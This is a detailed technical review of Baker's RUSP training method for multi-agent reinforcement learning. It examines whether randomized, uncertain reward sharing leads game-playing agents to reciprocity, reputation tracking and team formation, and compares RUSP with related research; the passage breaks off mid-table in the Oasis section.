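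The agents rarely encounter the test conditions in training, however. Half of two-player episodes use the selfish matrix, but each agent has four noise levels, one for each entry of T, and all four fall in the lowest tenth of their range in only 1 of 10,000 episodes. Baker reports that agents generally do better in most games if their inputs give the correct selfish weights but indicate maximum uncertainty.

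A referee of Baker's paper asked why agents that are certain they are selfish would cooperate at all, since they might have learned that other selfish agents defect. The referee suggested that they might cooperate because agents can't see each other's noise levels, so a selfish agent's co-player may still think the two are on the same team. The co-player might then respond to cooperation with more cooperation, which would make cooperating worthwhile for the selfish agent too. Kreps and colleagues reasoned similarly that a selfish player cooperates because the other player may not know that it is selfish.

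### The learning set-up

All agents in Baker's experiments learn with a neural network with memory (a recurrent policy), so they can respond to what happened several rounds ago. In the prisoner's dilemma, the network's inputs are both players' last moves, the current round number, and the agent's noisy view of T with its noise levels. The agent doesn't know when the episode will end. The inputs Baker lists also don't include the agent's reward, so it can't simply work out its weights in T from what it earns.

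The agents learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected, while limiting how much the policy changes in each update. A second network, the value function, predicts the expected reward. Random weights make this prediction difficult because the same round of play can be good for one agent and bad for another. In the example above, being exploited gave agent 2 a reward of 0.4, but it would have given a selfish agent −2.

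Baker therefore gives the value function the true matrix, along with the other agents' noisy views and noise levels. The value function can then separate the effect of an agent's moves from the effect of its randomly drawn weights. The policy never receives this information, and the agents don't need the value function after training.

In each episode, each agent also has a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version of the policy, chosen at random from all past versions. This method, called past play, means that agents keep meeting co-players that behave differently from their current selves. Baker found it extremely important for stable reciprocity.

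### What differs from earlier prosocial training

Baker names three ways RUSP differs from earlier methods that gave agents a stake in each other's rewards. It randomizes the whole reward transformation matrix instead of using a fixed mixture of an agent's own reward and the group's. It makes agents uncertain about their relationships. It also gives the relationships to the policy as an input instead of keeping them fixed for a whole population.

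Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) illustrate the older approach in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. Their agents train on 1 − α times their own reward plus α times their partner's, and in the experiments α stays at either 0 or 0.5 throughout training. They proved that if just one of the two players in a stag hunt is prosocial enough, learning leads both to hunt the stag. Their analysis let players respond to earlier rounds only through gradual learning, which ruled out strategies like tit-for-tat.

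*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) came closer to RUSP by giving the agents in some populations different preferences. Each of the 30 agents in a population had its own SVO, fixed throughout training, which set its preferred split between its own reward and the others' as an angle. An agent received its own reward minus a penalty that grew as the actual split moved away from that angle, so Baker's description of earlier rewards as fixed mixtures doesn't quite fit this method.

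An agent trained this way can still play the original game, but researchers can't switch off its preference, because the preference has shaped the whole policy and isn't a separate input. If the agent cooperates, it may simply be generous. With RUSP, researchers can give the same policy selfish weights and see whether it still cooperates.

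## Do the trained agents reciprocate, and which parts of the training matter?

Baker first tested RUSP agents in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Training episodes ended with probability 0.1 after every round, but every test game lasted exactly ten rounds. Both agents played the original selfish game in the tests, with noise-free inputs. The fixed length doesn't lead to backward induction, because the agents see the round number but not the length of the game. About 39% of training episodes reach a tenth round, and 90% of those continue to another round.

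### Measuring reciprocity

Baker trained each version of the method ten times from scratch and reported the average with a 90% confidence interval. One measure was how often an agent defected against a copy of itself. The other, a reciprocity score, was the number of times it defected against always-defect minus the number of times it defected against always-cooperate. Some familiar strategies would produce these counts over ten rounds:

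| Strategy | Defections against a copy | Against always-defect | Against always-cooperate | Reciprocity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Always-cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Tit-for-tat that forgives half of all defections | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

If a strategy responds only to the co-player's last move, its score is nine times its degree of reciprocity, because it can respond in nine of the ten rounds. A selfish co-player benefits from cooperating only once that degree reaches about 0.56, which corresponds to a score of 5. An agent that scores below 5 may reciprocate, but not enough to keep a selfish co-player cooperating.

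The score can't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because neither fixed policy ever changes its behavior. The difference matters in practice, since only tit-for-tat resumes cooperating with a defector who returns to cooperation. Baker warns that even tit-for-tat players may fail to recover from a mistake. If one of them defects by accident, the two take turns exploiting each other, and a second accident can leave both defecting permanently. The score also doesn't measure earnings. A selfish agent earns most by exploiting always-cooperate, but doing so lowers its score.

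### What the agents learned

The selfish baseline agents, trained with no social preferences and no noise, ended up defecting against each other. Agents trained with RUSP cooperated with copies of themselves, even though they did not share rewards during the test. They also defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so their cooperation was not unconditional.

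Agents learned to cooperate in fewer training iterations when σmax was higher, and Baker found that some noise was important for keeping reciprocity stable. Without noise, agents could still learn to reciprocate if they shared rewards unequally, and reciprocity failed to emerge only when teammates shared rewards equally. One referee's summary of the paper, that reciprocity never emerges without uncertainty, is therefore too strong.

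### Whose view is noisy

RUSP gives each agent its own noise levels and its own random errors. To find out which of these matters, Baker compared three versions with σmax at 0.5:

| Version | Noise levels | Random errors | Against a copy | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RUSP | Different | Different | Cooperates | Punishes it |
| Equal noise levels | Same | Different | Cooperates | Often keeps cooperating |
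| Identical noise | Same | Same | Defects | Defects |

When the agents had identical noise, neither could learn anything about the weights from the other's moves. Training ended in mutual defection without reciprocity, as Baker's hypothesis predicts.

When the agents have equal noise levels, their errors still differ, so each has some information that the other lacks, but neither is ever much better informed. They don't need to watch each other when the noise is low, and they have little to reveal when it is high. In standard RUSP, there is an 8% chance that one agent sees a given weight with a noise level below 0.1 while the other's noise level is above 0.4. The second agent then has a lot to learn from the first.

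The agents trained with equal levels were therefore less reciprocal, and their cooperation was easy to exploit. An agent that cooperates for ten rounds with always-defect finishes with −20 points, when it could have had 0. The test inputs show the agent that only its own payoff counts, so after several rounds of defection, no belief about the co-player's motives could justify continuing to cooperate. The agents seem to have carried over a habit from training, where they almost never saw inputs like these.

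### Meeting old versions of the policy

Past play at its standard rate of 10% pairs a current agent with an old version of the policy in 18% of two-player episodes. When Baker removed past play, reciprocity became much less stable.

Baker doesn't examine why, but once everyone cooperates, an agent that has stopped punishing defectors earns as much as one that hasn't. Training then no longer favors punishment, and the policy can drift toward naive cooperation until defecting earns more again. Old versions from the early, uncooperative part of training still expose agents to defection. Agents meet those versions less often as training goes on, because Baker drew uniformly from all past versions. If training saved versions at regular intervals, an agent at iteration 700 would meet one from the first 100 iterations in only 1.4% of its episodes.

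### Equal and unequal sharing

Most research on teams of learning agents uses what Baker calls hard teams, whose members share rewards equally. RUSP's standard teams are soft, because members draw their weights at random. To compare the two, Baker replaced the uniform distribution with a beta distribution. With β fixed at 1, an α of 1 gives the uniform draw, and a larger α pushes the weights toward 1. At α = 100, the highest value in the experiment, nearly all weights are close to 1 before normalization, so in a team of two, each agent puts a weight of about one half on its own payoff and one half on its teammate's.

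Hardness removes the cases in which teammates have mixed motives. The chance that a group member does best to defect in a single round is 1/2 to the power α + 1:

| α | Average weight drawn | Chance that a group member does best to defect in a single round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (soft) | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.05% |
| 100 (hard) | 0.99 | Practically zero |

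Softer teams and higher σmax both made reciprocity appear sooner. When σmax was zero and the teams were hard, reciprocity never appeared. Agents trained this way know exactly whether they share everything equally or share nothing, so they can cooperate in the first case and defect in the second regardless of what the co-player does.

Agents in hard teams learned to reciprocate when they had noisy views, and agents in soft teams did so without noise. The soft-team result doesn't quite fit the idea that reciprocity comes from hidden relationships, because those agents knew all the weights. Either hiding the weights or varying them can therefore lead to reciprocity.

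These results are less precise than they sound. In this experiment, Baker counted a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least once more against always-defect than against always-cooperate. For a strategy that responds only to the last move, that threshold corresponds to a degree of reciprocity of about 0.11, far below the 0.56 needed to keep a selfish co-player cooperating. "Never" here means in none of ten runs. If reciprocity actually appeared in a quarter of such runs, ten runs would still show none about 6% of the time.

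### Why selfish agents that know they are selfish still cooperate

The referee of Baker's paper who raised this question suggested the co-player's possible uncertainty as one cause, and wondered whether another was that agents rarely met consistently selfish co-players in training.

Baker's reply gave separate explanations for training with and without noise. With noise, some training episodes pair a selfish agent that is certain of its weights with a selfish agent that is uncertain of its own. The uncertain agent has reason to follow the other's lead, so the certain agent experiences both cooperation and defection, depending on its own actions. It can learn that it benefits from cooperating with a follower.

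This carries over to the test because an agent cannot infer from its own certainty that its co-player is also certain. The agent sees the test as an ordinary episode with a co-player that is probably unsure and can be led into cooperating.

One could test this explanation by letting agents see each other's noise levels. If it is right, two certain, selfish agents should cooperate less when each can see that the other is certain. Baker reports no such experiment. After the paper's first version, Baker did add that agents generally do better when their inputs indicate maximum uncertainty. This fits the idea that doubt encourages cooperation, but Baker reports it only as an anecdote, without figures.

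The explanation can't apply to agents trained without noise. They see the true weights, and in half of their two-player episodes both agents are completely selfish. Baker suggested that these agents learn to cooperate because reward sharing varies smoothly. When an agent shares a lot, cooperation is directly in its interest. As it shares less, this becomes less clear, but there is no sudden jump to a game in which cooperation seems pointless.

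The payoffs show how gradual the change is. Let s again be the weight an agent puts on its own payoff, and suppose its co-player is unforgiving and will defect for good after one defection. Mutual cooperation gives the agent a training reward of 2 a round, whatever s is. Exploiting the co-player gives 4s − 2(1 − s) = 6s − 2 once, followed by 0 in every later round. If δ is the chance of another round, the agent does at least as well by cooperating when

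2/(1 − δ) ≥ 6s − 2, that is, when δ ≥ (6s − 4)/(6s − 2).

This holds for s above 2/3. Below that, cooperation is worthwhile even in a single round. The last column of this table gives the corresponding requirement for a co-player that responds only to the agent's last move, with δ at 0.9:

| Weight on own payoff (s) | Reward for exploiting a cooperator | Chance of another round needed with an unforgiving co-player | Degree of reciprocity needed at δ = 0.9 |
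|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 1 (selfish) | 4.0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

For an agent that trains only with s = 1, cooperation is worthwhile only if its co-player reciprocates strongly, and early in training none do. At s = 0.7, a degree of reciprocity of 0.1 is enough, and a half-trained network might show that much by chance. The same network plays at every value of s and tends to treat similar inputs alike, so if it learns to reciprocate at 0.7, it will probably do so to some extent at 0.8. That makes cooperation worthwhile there too, and so on up to 1. Soft teams give an agent an s between 2/3 and 1 in one out of every eight two-player episodes. Hard teams practically never do, so agents face a jump in s from 0.5 to 1.

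Baker pointed out that the failure of hard teams without noise partly supports this explanation. But hard teams also give both agents the same motives in every episode, whereas with soft teams cooperation is the better choice for only one of the two agents in 19% of episodes. The comparison therefore can't show whether the gradual steps or the differences in motive matter more. The steps also don't explain why an agent would start punishing defectors, although past play may help by supplying some defectors to punish.

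The identical-noise result is harder to explain. Those agents trained with soft teams, so they had the same gradual steps, and they shared the same view of the weights, as agents trained without noise do. Yet they ended up defecting, while agents without noise could learn to cooperate. Perhaps shared noise makes the steps hard to tell apart, since an agent can't tell whether its s is 0.7 or 0.9, but gives the agent no reason to watch its co-player. Baker presents the result as evidence that unequal information matters, but it may show only that noise does harm when agents can't learn from each other.

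### What the referees objected to

According to the area chair, two of the four referees of Baker's paper thought it groundbreaking and two thought it wasn't ready for publication. The area chair found the results compelling but said the method's robustness was unclear. The ablations partly justify that concern, because small changes to the noise were enough to turn reciprocators into naive cooperators or defectors.

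One referee of Baker's paper objected that the prisoner's dilemma experiments used only one set of payoffs. Baker replied that testing several was not standard practice, that these were the first payoffs tried, and that changing them should only move the discount factor at which strategies such as grim trigger become equilibria. This addresses any suspicion that Baker picked favorable payoffs, and Baker is right about equilibria. But payoffs also affect what agents can learn. If cooperating costs c and gives the co-player b, a selfish agent gains from cooperating only if its co-player's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/(0.9b). This threshold is 0.56 for Baker's game, where b is 2c, but 0.93 if b is 1.2c and only 0.22 if b is 5c. The payoffs also affect how often RUSP makes cooperation worthwhile in a single round, which within shared groups is 75% of the time in Baker's game, 58% if b is 1.2c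 and 90% if b is 5c.

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, tested hard teams at different ratios of benefit to cost. They had 30 agents play the prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen partners over a million episodes. The agents belonged to fixed teams that shared rewards equally, and they knew which team each partner came from. Five teams of six always learned to cooperate with teammates. When the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost, as in Baker's game, they defected against everyone else. When it was five times the cost, they cooperated with outsiders too, even though the researchers' analysis of a single round suggested that agents should defect. Radke and colleagues describe this behavior as reciprocal, but agents saw only their partner's team, not its past moves, so they couldn't treat a cooperator and a defector from the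 same team differently. The results show that what hard teams learn depends on the payoffs, so Baker's finding for one ratio may not hold at others, but they don't show whether hard teams without noise can learn reciprocity when the benefit is larger.

Several referees also wanted comparisons with more than a selfish baseline, which was almost certain to do badly. Baker replied that no other method had produced both reciprocity and team formation, that the referees had not named specific alternatives, and that testing every method that achieves some of these behaviors would be a separate project. One referee had in fact mentioned inequity aversion and reward shaping, and still wanted to see them after reading the reply. For the two-player game, methods in which agents take account of how their co-players learn were also a natural comparison. Baker notes that these had already found reciprocal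 strategies, though they would probably need too much computation for large models and many agents. The paper therefore shows that RUSP works where selfish training fails, but not that it works better than other remedies. The ablations are more informative than the selfish baseline because each changes only one part of the method.

Baker answered the criticism that the paper lacked theory less fully than any other. Baker repeated the intuition that agents adapt when they face uncertainty, pointed to the experiments and welcomed future work on a game-theoretic justification. Some later work comes close to providing one. Willis and colleagues define a self-interest level that covers the RUSP episodes in which agents need no reciprocity, but not the ones in which they do.

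Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved that randomizing rewards can help learning agents find cooperation in a stag hunt. Suppose two players get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets −10 and the other gets 3. Starting from random policies, ordinary learning then finds the stag outcome at most 16% of the time. Their method creates several copies of the game with random payoffs, trains agents separately on each, and keeps the policies that do best in the original game. With ten random copies, the chance that at least one produces stag hunters is above 99%.

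The repeated prisoner's dilemma itself contains a stag hunt. If each player could only choose between tit-for-tat and always-defect in Baker's training game, two tit-for-tat players would average 20 points each and two defectors would get 0. A tit-for-tat player matched with a defector would lose 2, and the defector would gain 4. This stag hunt is easy, since tit-for-tat is the better choice once the chance of meeting another tit-for-tat player exceeds one ninth. Selfish learners fail because they don't start with tit-for-tat as an option and have to develop it one reaction at a time. The theorems of Tang and colleagues don't address this problem. Their method also has no counterpart to the hidden weights, because it trains separate policies for each set of payoffs instead of one policy for all of them.

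### Replications and related results

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated or directly extended Baker's two-player experiment. Several papers cite it when discussing reward sharing, but the evidence that RUSP produces direct reciprocity still comes from one paper, which used one set of payoffs and ten runs per condition.

The closest recent result comes from Weis and colleagues, whose selfish agents learned to cooperate by training partly against simple players with random strategies. Their games lasted 100 rounds, and they repeated the training with ten random seeds. To see how the cooperation arises, they first trained an agent only against the simple players. It learned to identify during a game what sort of player it faced and to switch to the most profitable response. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion,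 which means getting the co-player to cooperate while keeping a larger share of the rewards. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both became cooperative.

This suggests another way RUSP might work. Random weights produce co-players that behave in many different ways, as the random strategies do for Weis and colleagues, and an agent that adapts to its co-players gives them a reason to influence it. Variety among co-players may then matter most, with reward sharing as one way to create it. The two methods can still produce different agents, however. The agent that Weis and colleagues trained only on simple players looks for the most profitable response, which is to defect both against players that always defect and against players that always cooperate. It would therefore score close to zero on Baker's test of reciprocity, while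 RUSP agents treated the cooperator better than the defector.

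## Do agents learn to judge others by how they treat third parties?

Direct reciprocity works only between agents that meet repeatedly. In a larger group, an agent also meets co-players it has only seen playing with others, and to know which of them to trust, it must remember how they treated those others. The two-player experiment could not show whether agents learn this with RUSP, so Baker also trained groups of three.

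### The three-agent game

At every step, the game picks two of the three agents at random to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. The third agent sits out but sees both moves. Baker doubled the average length of an episode to 20 steps so that each agent would have enough turns. On average, an agent plays in about 13 steps and meets each co-player in about seven. After any meeting, the same two agents have an 86% chance of meeting again before the episode ends, close to the 90% in the two-player game. With an average of ten steps, the chance would have been 75%.

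Each agent receives a new name tag at the start of every episode, a list of 16 random numbers between 0 and 1 that the others can see and use to tell it apart. An agent therefore can't learn over the course of training that a particular tag belongs to a defector, and has to link tags to behavior within the episode. The game keeps no reputation scores, so the agent can only keep track of who did what in its own network's memory. Baker trained this network on stretches of 20 steps instead of the usual 5, so that it could learn to use what it had seen much earlier.

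### What a bystander can learn

Seeing how a co-player treats someone else is weaker evidence than being on the receiving end. Take again an uninformed agent and a co-player that knows the weights and cooperates only when this pays in the current round. In a group of three, the agent can work out the following:

| What the agent has seen | Chance that it shares a group with the co-player | Expected gain from cooperating with the co-player this round |
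|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 44% | −0.67 |
| Co-player cooperated with the agent | 100% | +0.75 |
| Co-player defected against the agent | 17% | −1.38 |
| Co-player cooperated with the third agent | 75% | 0 |
| Co-player defected against the third agent | 29% | −1 |

A co-player that helps the third agent must share a group with that agent, but the bystander may not belong to the same group. The bystander therefore only breaks even by cooperating and needs some further reason to do it, such as the prospect of later rounds. Evidence that the co-player defected is more useful, since it makes cooperating clearly worse than before.

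### Hold Out and Prior Rapport

Baker used two tests, which one of the paper's referees found "rather confusing". Each involves the agent being tested, a second trained agent and a player with a fixed strategy.

| | Hold Out | Prior Rapport |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | The fixed player and the second trained agent play each other while the tested agent watches | The tested agent plays the second trained agent for a few steps |
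| Middle | The same continues | The second trained agent plays the fixed player while the tested agent watches |
| End | The tested agent plays the fixed player for the first time, in the last step | The tested agent plays both of the others |
| Fixed player | Always-defect in some games, always-cooperate in others | Always-defect |
| Ideal behavior | Defect against always-defect and cooperate with always-cooperate | Cooperate with the trained agent and defect against always-defect |

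In Hold Out, agents trained with RUSP and noisy views treated the fixed player the way that player had treated others much more often than not. This is impressive because the situation was so rare in training, where an agent sits out any given step with probability one third and so would sit out ten particular steps in a row only about once in 59,000 times. Selfish agents saw exactly the same moves but never learned to reciprocate in this test, and neither did RUSP agents trained without noise. In the two-player game, agents in soft teams could learn reciprocity without noise, so uncertainty seems to matter more in Hold Out. One likely reason is that an agent that already knows all the weights has nothing to learn about them from watching.

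The results in Prior Rapport were weaker. Only agents trained with both noise and a large amount of past play cooperated more with the partner they knew than with the defector. Even in the best training runs, the difference was at most 60%, and Baker describes the behavior as "by no means perfect". Baker's figures are for a maximum uncertainty of 0.5, after 1,000 training iterations.

Prior Rapport is harder in a way that Baker doesn't discuss. The second trained agent is a reciprocator, so it will probably start defecting against the always-defect player. The tested agent then sees both of them defect. If it judged each co-player by its latest move alone, it would treat them the same. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the known weakness of image scoring, a rule that gives cooperators a good reputation and defectors a bad one. Image scoring is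 unstable in models of evolution because it doesn't distinguish justified defections from unjustified ones. Under more robust rules, reputation also depends on the recipient's reputation, so refusing to help a known defector doesn't harm one's own.

### Does Prior Rapport test indirect reciprocity?

The published version of Baker's paper makes clear that past play happens only in training, and that both trained agents use the latest policy in the Prior Rapport test. A referee had mistakenly thought that the rate of past play, 50% in one case, determined how often the tested agent faced a partner it already knew, and so asked whether the test partly measures direct reciprocity.

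The doubt is still justified, because the tested agent has played its friendly partner before. Cooperating with that partner is direct reciprocity, and only its treatment of the defector depends on what the agent has seen happen to someone else. An agent that repaid its own partners and defected against all strangers would behave perfectly in Prior Rapport without tracking anyone's reputation.

Hold Out rules out this explanation because the tested agent has no experience of its own with the fixed player. But when the fixed player always defects, the second trained agent soon defects too, and when the fixed player always cooperates, both probably cooperate. An agent could therefore pass by defecting whenever it has seen a lot of defection, without remembering who defected. Baker acknowledges that Hold Out doesn't show whether agents track individual reputations, and introduced Prior Rapport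 for that reason.

Each test therefore rules out the simpler explanation that the other leaves open, but neither rules out both. A cleaner test would need only three players. The trained agent would watch an always-cooperate player and an always-defect player play each other, then play each of them itself. It would have no history with either, and the general level of defection would be the same for both. Baker reports no such test. The area chair judged that the paper's results offer some evidence for its claims without confirming them, and that judgment fits this experiment well.

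### Hostile partners

After the first version of the paper, Baker tried antisocial preferences (negative weights on other agents' rewards) and found that reputation emerged "much more stably". Baker calls this unsurprising in hindsight but reports it only as an anecdote, without data, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or how negative the weights were.

There is a good reason to expect it, however. With weights of zero or more, the least generous agent RUSP can produce is a selfish one, and a reciprocator can give a selfish agent a reason to cooperate. Suppose instead that an agent puts a weight of 1 on its own payoff and v on its co-player's, and that the co-player plays grim trigger. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 + 2v a round to the agent, and exploiting the co-player is worth 4 − 2v once. In the two-player game with δ = 0.9, cooperating is worthwhile only if

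10(2 + 2v) ≥ 4 − 2v, that is, if v is at least about −0.73.

An agent with a lower weight defects even against the least forgiving co-player. At v = −1, it gets nothing from mutual cooperation, because its co-player's gain cancels its own.

Agents with negative weights keep defecting however well the others have learned to reciprocate, so a bystander always benefits from recognizing them. An agent that opens with cooperation against an unrecognized defector loses 2 points. If 1% of strangers are hostile, remembering who they are saves an average of 0.02 points per stranger, which could easily be too little to affect training. If 25% are hostile, it saves 0.5. Past play probably helps for the same reason, because some old versions defect. When each co-player has the usual 10% chance of being an old version, at least one of an agent's two co-players is an old version in 19% of episodes. With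 a 50% chance, this rises to 75%. But fewer old versions defect as training continues, while negative weights would supply defectors at a constant rate.

### Learning reputation from an agent's own reward

More recent work produces indirect reciprocity without changing whose rewards the agents care about. Some of it gives the agents ready-made reputations. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), each agent has a label, good or bad, and a rule chosen by the researchers updates it after every game. The agents have to learn only how to act on the labels, whereas Baker's agents had neither labels nor a rule for updating them.

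Lin and colleagues use a donation game, in which one agent at a time decides how much to give to another. Giving costs the donor up to 1 and brings the recipient up to 10. The recipient then publishes a signal between 0 and 1 about the donor, and future donors can read it. A gift can therefore pay off only through a chain of other agents' decisions: it affects the recipient's signal, which affects the donor's reputation, which affects what later donors give. Giving slightly more is worthwhile if

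10 × (effect of the gift on the signal) × (effect of the signal on reputation) × (effect of reputation on later gifts) > 1,

with the left side added up over all later donors and over longer chains. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to discover this link from rewards that arrive much later and depend on many other things. Lin and colleagues instead calculate it. Their learner watches the other agents, trains small networks to predict how each of them gives and signals, and simulates games with these networks. It can then trace how a small change in its own behavior would pass through everyone else's reactions and alter its reward.

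In the main test, the learner played with two fixed agents, one of which always defected. The other gave more when its own reputation and the recipient's were high, so the learner had to earn a good reputation and praise this partner when it was generous. The learner learned to do both in all 20 training runs and reached 99% of the benchmark payoff. Three standard methods that learn from sampled rewards reached 69% to 80%, and their agents gave the same amount whatever the recipient's reputation.

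Agents in that test could meet the same partner repeatedly, so the test mixes direct and indirect reciprocity, as Prior Rapport does. When Lin and colleagues let each pair meet only once in each role, the learner's payoff fell to about 80% of the benchmark. The learner still gave according to reputation in six of seven runs, but in all seven its signals no longer depended on what the donor had done.

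The fixed agents already rewarded good reputations, so the learner was finding the best response to a system the researchers had built. This doesn't explain how such a system could begin. Lin and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Anastassacos and others in which learning agents failed to develop cooperation from scratch, even with public reputation labels, unless the researchers added fixed-strategy agents or an extra reward.

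In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a reputation system to emerge among agents that were all learning from their own rewards. Each agent scores every other agent from −1 to 1, shares its scores with its neighbors in a network, and learns both how to update the scores and how to act on them. Ten agents in a network with a few well-connected members cooperated 73% of the time. Ordinary learners that received the same scores as inputs ended up defecting, much as Baker's selfish agents ignored the moves they saw.

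The system that emerged can be strange. When all ten agents were neighbors, cooperating lowered a co-player's score and defecting raised it. Two agents with neutral scores would cooperate, mark each other down, defect at the next meeting and mark each other up. Song and colleagues call this an equilibrium, but in their example an agent that defects when it should cooperate earns 0.5 and then loses 0.3, for the same total of 0.2 as an agent that follows the pattern. With their discount factor of 0.99, the defector earns very slightly more. This kind of score organizes turn-taking but doesn't give cooperators a good reputation.

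The three methods replace each other's assumptions with different ones:

| | Baker | Lin and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | Random shares of all agents' rewards | Own reward | Own reward |
| Co-players in training | Copies and older versions of the policy | Fixed agents that already follow set rules | Other learners |
| Where reputation is stored | In each agent's memory | In public signals | In scores that neighbors share |
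| Benefit of cooperation divided by its cost | 2 | 10 in the main test | 1.7 in most tests |
| Largest group tested for reputation | 3 | 30 | 60 |

Baker's method requires control over every agent's rewards during training, and every agent has to see every move. Direct observation avoids false gossip, which cut cooperation from 73% to 47% when Song and colleagues let agents misreport their scores. Observing every move becomes less realistic as groups grow, but gossip also works less well in larger groups. With the same amount of training, cooperation in Song and colleagues' networks fell to 40% among 30 agents and 34% among 60, and they suspect that reputations spread too slowly.

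## Do stable teams form, and at whose expense?

In the games described so far, agents could choose how to treat their co-players but not which co-players they met. Agents that can pick their partners can also drop them. Baker therefore treats team formation as a social dilemma in which agents that start out alike must form teams and then resist abandoning a teammate for a short-term gain. Baker trained RUSP agents on two games of this kind, an abstract one called Prisoner's Buddy and a simulated physical world called Oasis.

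### Prisoner's Buddy

In each round, each of five agents either chooses one of the others or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice isn't returned gets −2, and the agent it chose gets 1. Sitting out brings 0. An episode has about ten scored rounds, separated by four free steps in which agents can see each other's choices and look for a partner without gaining or losing points.

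Five agents can form at most two pairs, with one left over. The average is then (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 0)/5 = 1.6 points per round, or 16 points over ten rounds.

With only two players, the game is a stag hunt. An agent that chooses a co-player instead of sitting out gains 1 point if the co-player also chooses it and loses 2 if not, so choosing is worthwhile only if the co-player will choose the agent with a probability above two thirds. An untrained agent that sits out half the time and otherwise picks at random chooses any given co-player one time in eight. A selfish agent therefore learns that sitting out is better, and this advantage grows as more agents sit out. Baker's selfish agents formed no teams and earned 0.

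Sharing rewards makes it easier for agents to start choosing each other. If the two agents form their own group and the first puts weight s on its own payoff and 1 − s on the other's, the first does better by choosing the other when q is above s − 1/3. Training starts with q at one eighth, so any agent with s below about 0.46 already does better by choosing its teammate. As each agent learns to do so, q rises for its teammate, which then does better by choosing back even at higher values of s.

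Baker illustrates the temptation to switch partners with three agents. Alice and Bob are a team, and Eve wants to replace Bob. If Alice and Eve choose each other while Bob still chooses Alice, Alice gets 2 from the new partnership and 1 from Bob's unreturned choice, for a total of 3 instead of the usual 2. Bob gets −2. The full set of payoffs makes this less tempting than it sounds. These are Alice's points in a round in which Bob chooses Alice:

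| Alice's move | Eve chooses Alice | Eve sits out |
|---|---|---|
| Choose Bob | 3 | 2 |
| Choose Eve | 3 | −1 |
| Sit out | 2 | 1 |

If Eve chooses Alice while Bob is also choosing Alice, Alice gets 3 whether or not Alice leaves Bob for Eve. The extra point comes from being chosen by two agents, so betraying Bob adds nothing in that round. Once two pairs exist, no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone, so the pairs are a Nash equilibrium even in a single round. Over time, Alice can gain by alternating between Bob and Eve. If both keep choosing Alice, Alice earns 3 a round, while Bob and Eve average 0, no more than they would get by sitting out.

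Prisoner's Buddy is therefore mainly a problem of finding a partner and only slightly a prisoner's dilemma, so it is more impressive that RUSP agents found partners than that they kept them. When Baker tested the agents on their own rewards alone, they paired up, and the first pairs to form often lasted the whole episode.

Baker also reports that teams were more stable when agents trained with more noise. A referee thought randomized preferences clearly helped but was not convinced that noise did, and asked for a statistical test. Baker agreed to soften the claim, but the published paper still makes it without a test.

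In a further experiment, the usual random grouping of agents led to more stable teams than a fully random matrix did. Baker suspected that agents learn to pair up because they often train in small groups, but could not verify this. One in seven episodes with five agents has the ideal grouping of two pairs and a single agent. The grouped agents may instead have done better because, unlike the others, they had sometimes trained as completely selfish agents, as they are in the test.

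Baker counts long-lasting teams as a success. The average reward doesn't depend on who sits out, but each agent's reward does. With two fixed pairs, four agents earn 20 points each over ten rounds and the fifth earns nothing. If all five took turns sitting out, each would earn 16.

### Oasis

In Oasis, three agents move around a simulated physical space with one source of food, which can sustain only two of them. Each agent starts with the maximum health of 20 and loses 1 per step. The food provides between 2.1 and 2.7 health per step, depending on the episode. An agent can eat, attack or do nothing, and an attack on a nearby agent reduces the victim's health by 5. An agent earns 1 point for every step it is alive and loses 100 when it dies. After dying, it waits at the edge for 100 steps, earning nothing, before it returns with full health.

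Baker's dilemma again involves Alice, Bob and Eve. Alice and Bob have driven Eve out, but Bob was injured in the fight. When Eve returns at full strength, Alice could side with Eve against the weakened Bob, or stay loyal and keep a reliable teammate.

Baker found that RUSP agents had a higher average reward and fewer deaths than selfish agents. Deaths were spread fairly evenly among selfish agents, but among RUSP agents they fell increasingly on one agent as training went on. With σmax at 1, up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent. Agents trained with noise also did better than those trained without it.

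Whichever agent dies, it loses 100 points and then goes 100 steps without reward, a loss of about 200 points in all. Average reward therefore mostly reflects the number of deaths, and it cannot distinguish a team of two from three agents that take turns dying. The share of deaths that fall on one agent does distinguish them, but it also rises when there are fewer deaths. If an episode has three deaths and chance alone decides who dies, the agent that dies most still accounts for 63% of them on average. RUSP agents died less often than selfish agents, which may explain some of the difference in this share, although chance would hardly produce 90% unless deaths were very rare.

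A team's success also depends on how it treats the outsider. Suppose two agents never die during a 1,000-step episode, and so earn 1,000 points each. Depending on what they do to the third, the rough totals are:

| What the two teammates do | Outsider survives after each return | Outsider's deaths | Outsider's reward | Average reward of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill it as soon as it returns | 3 steps | 10 | −940 | 350 |
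| Keep it away from the food | 20 steps | 8 | −670 | 440 |
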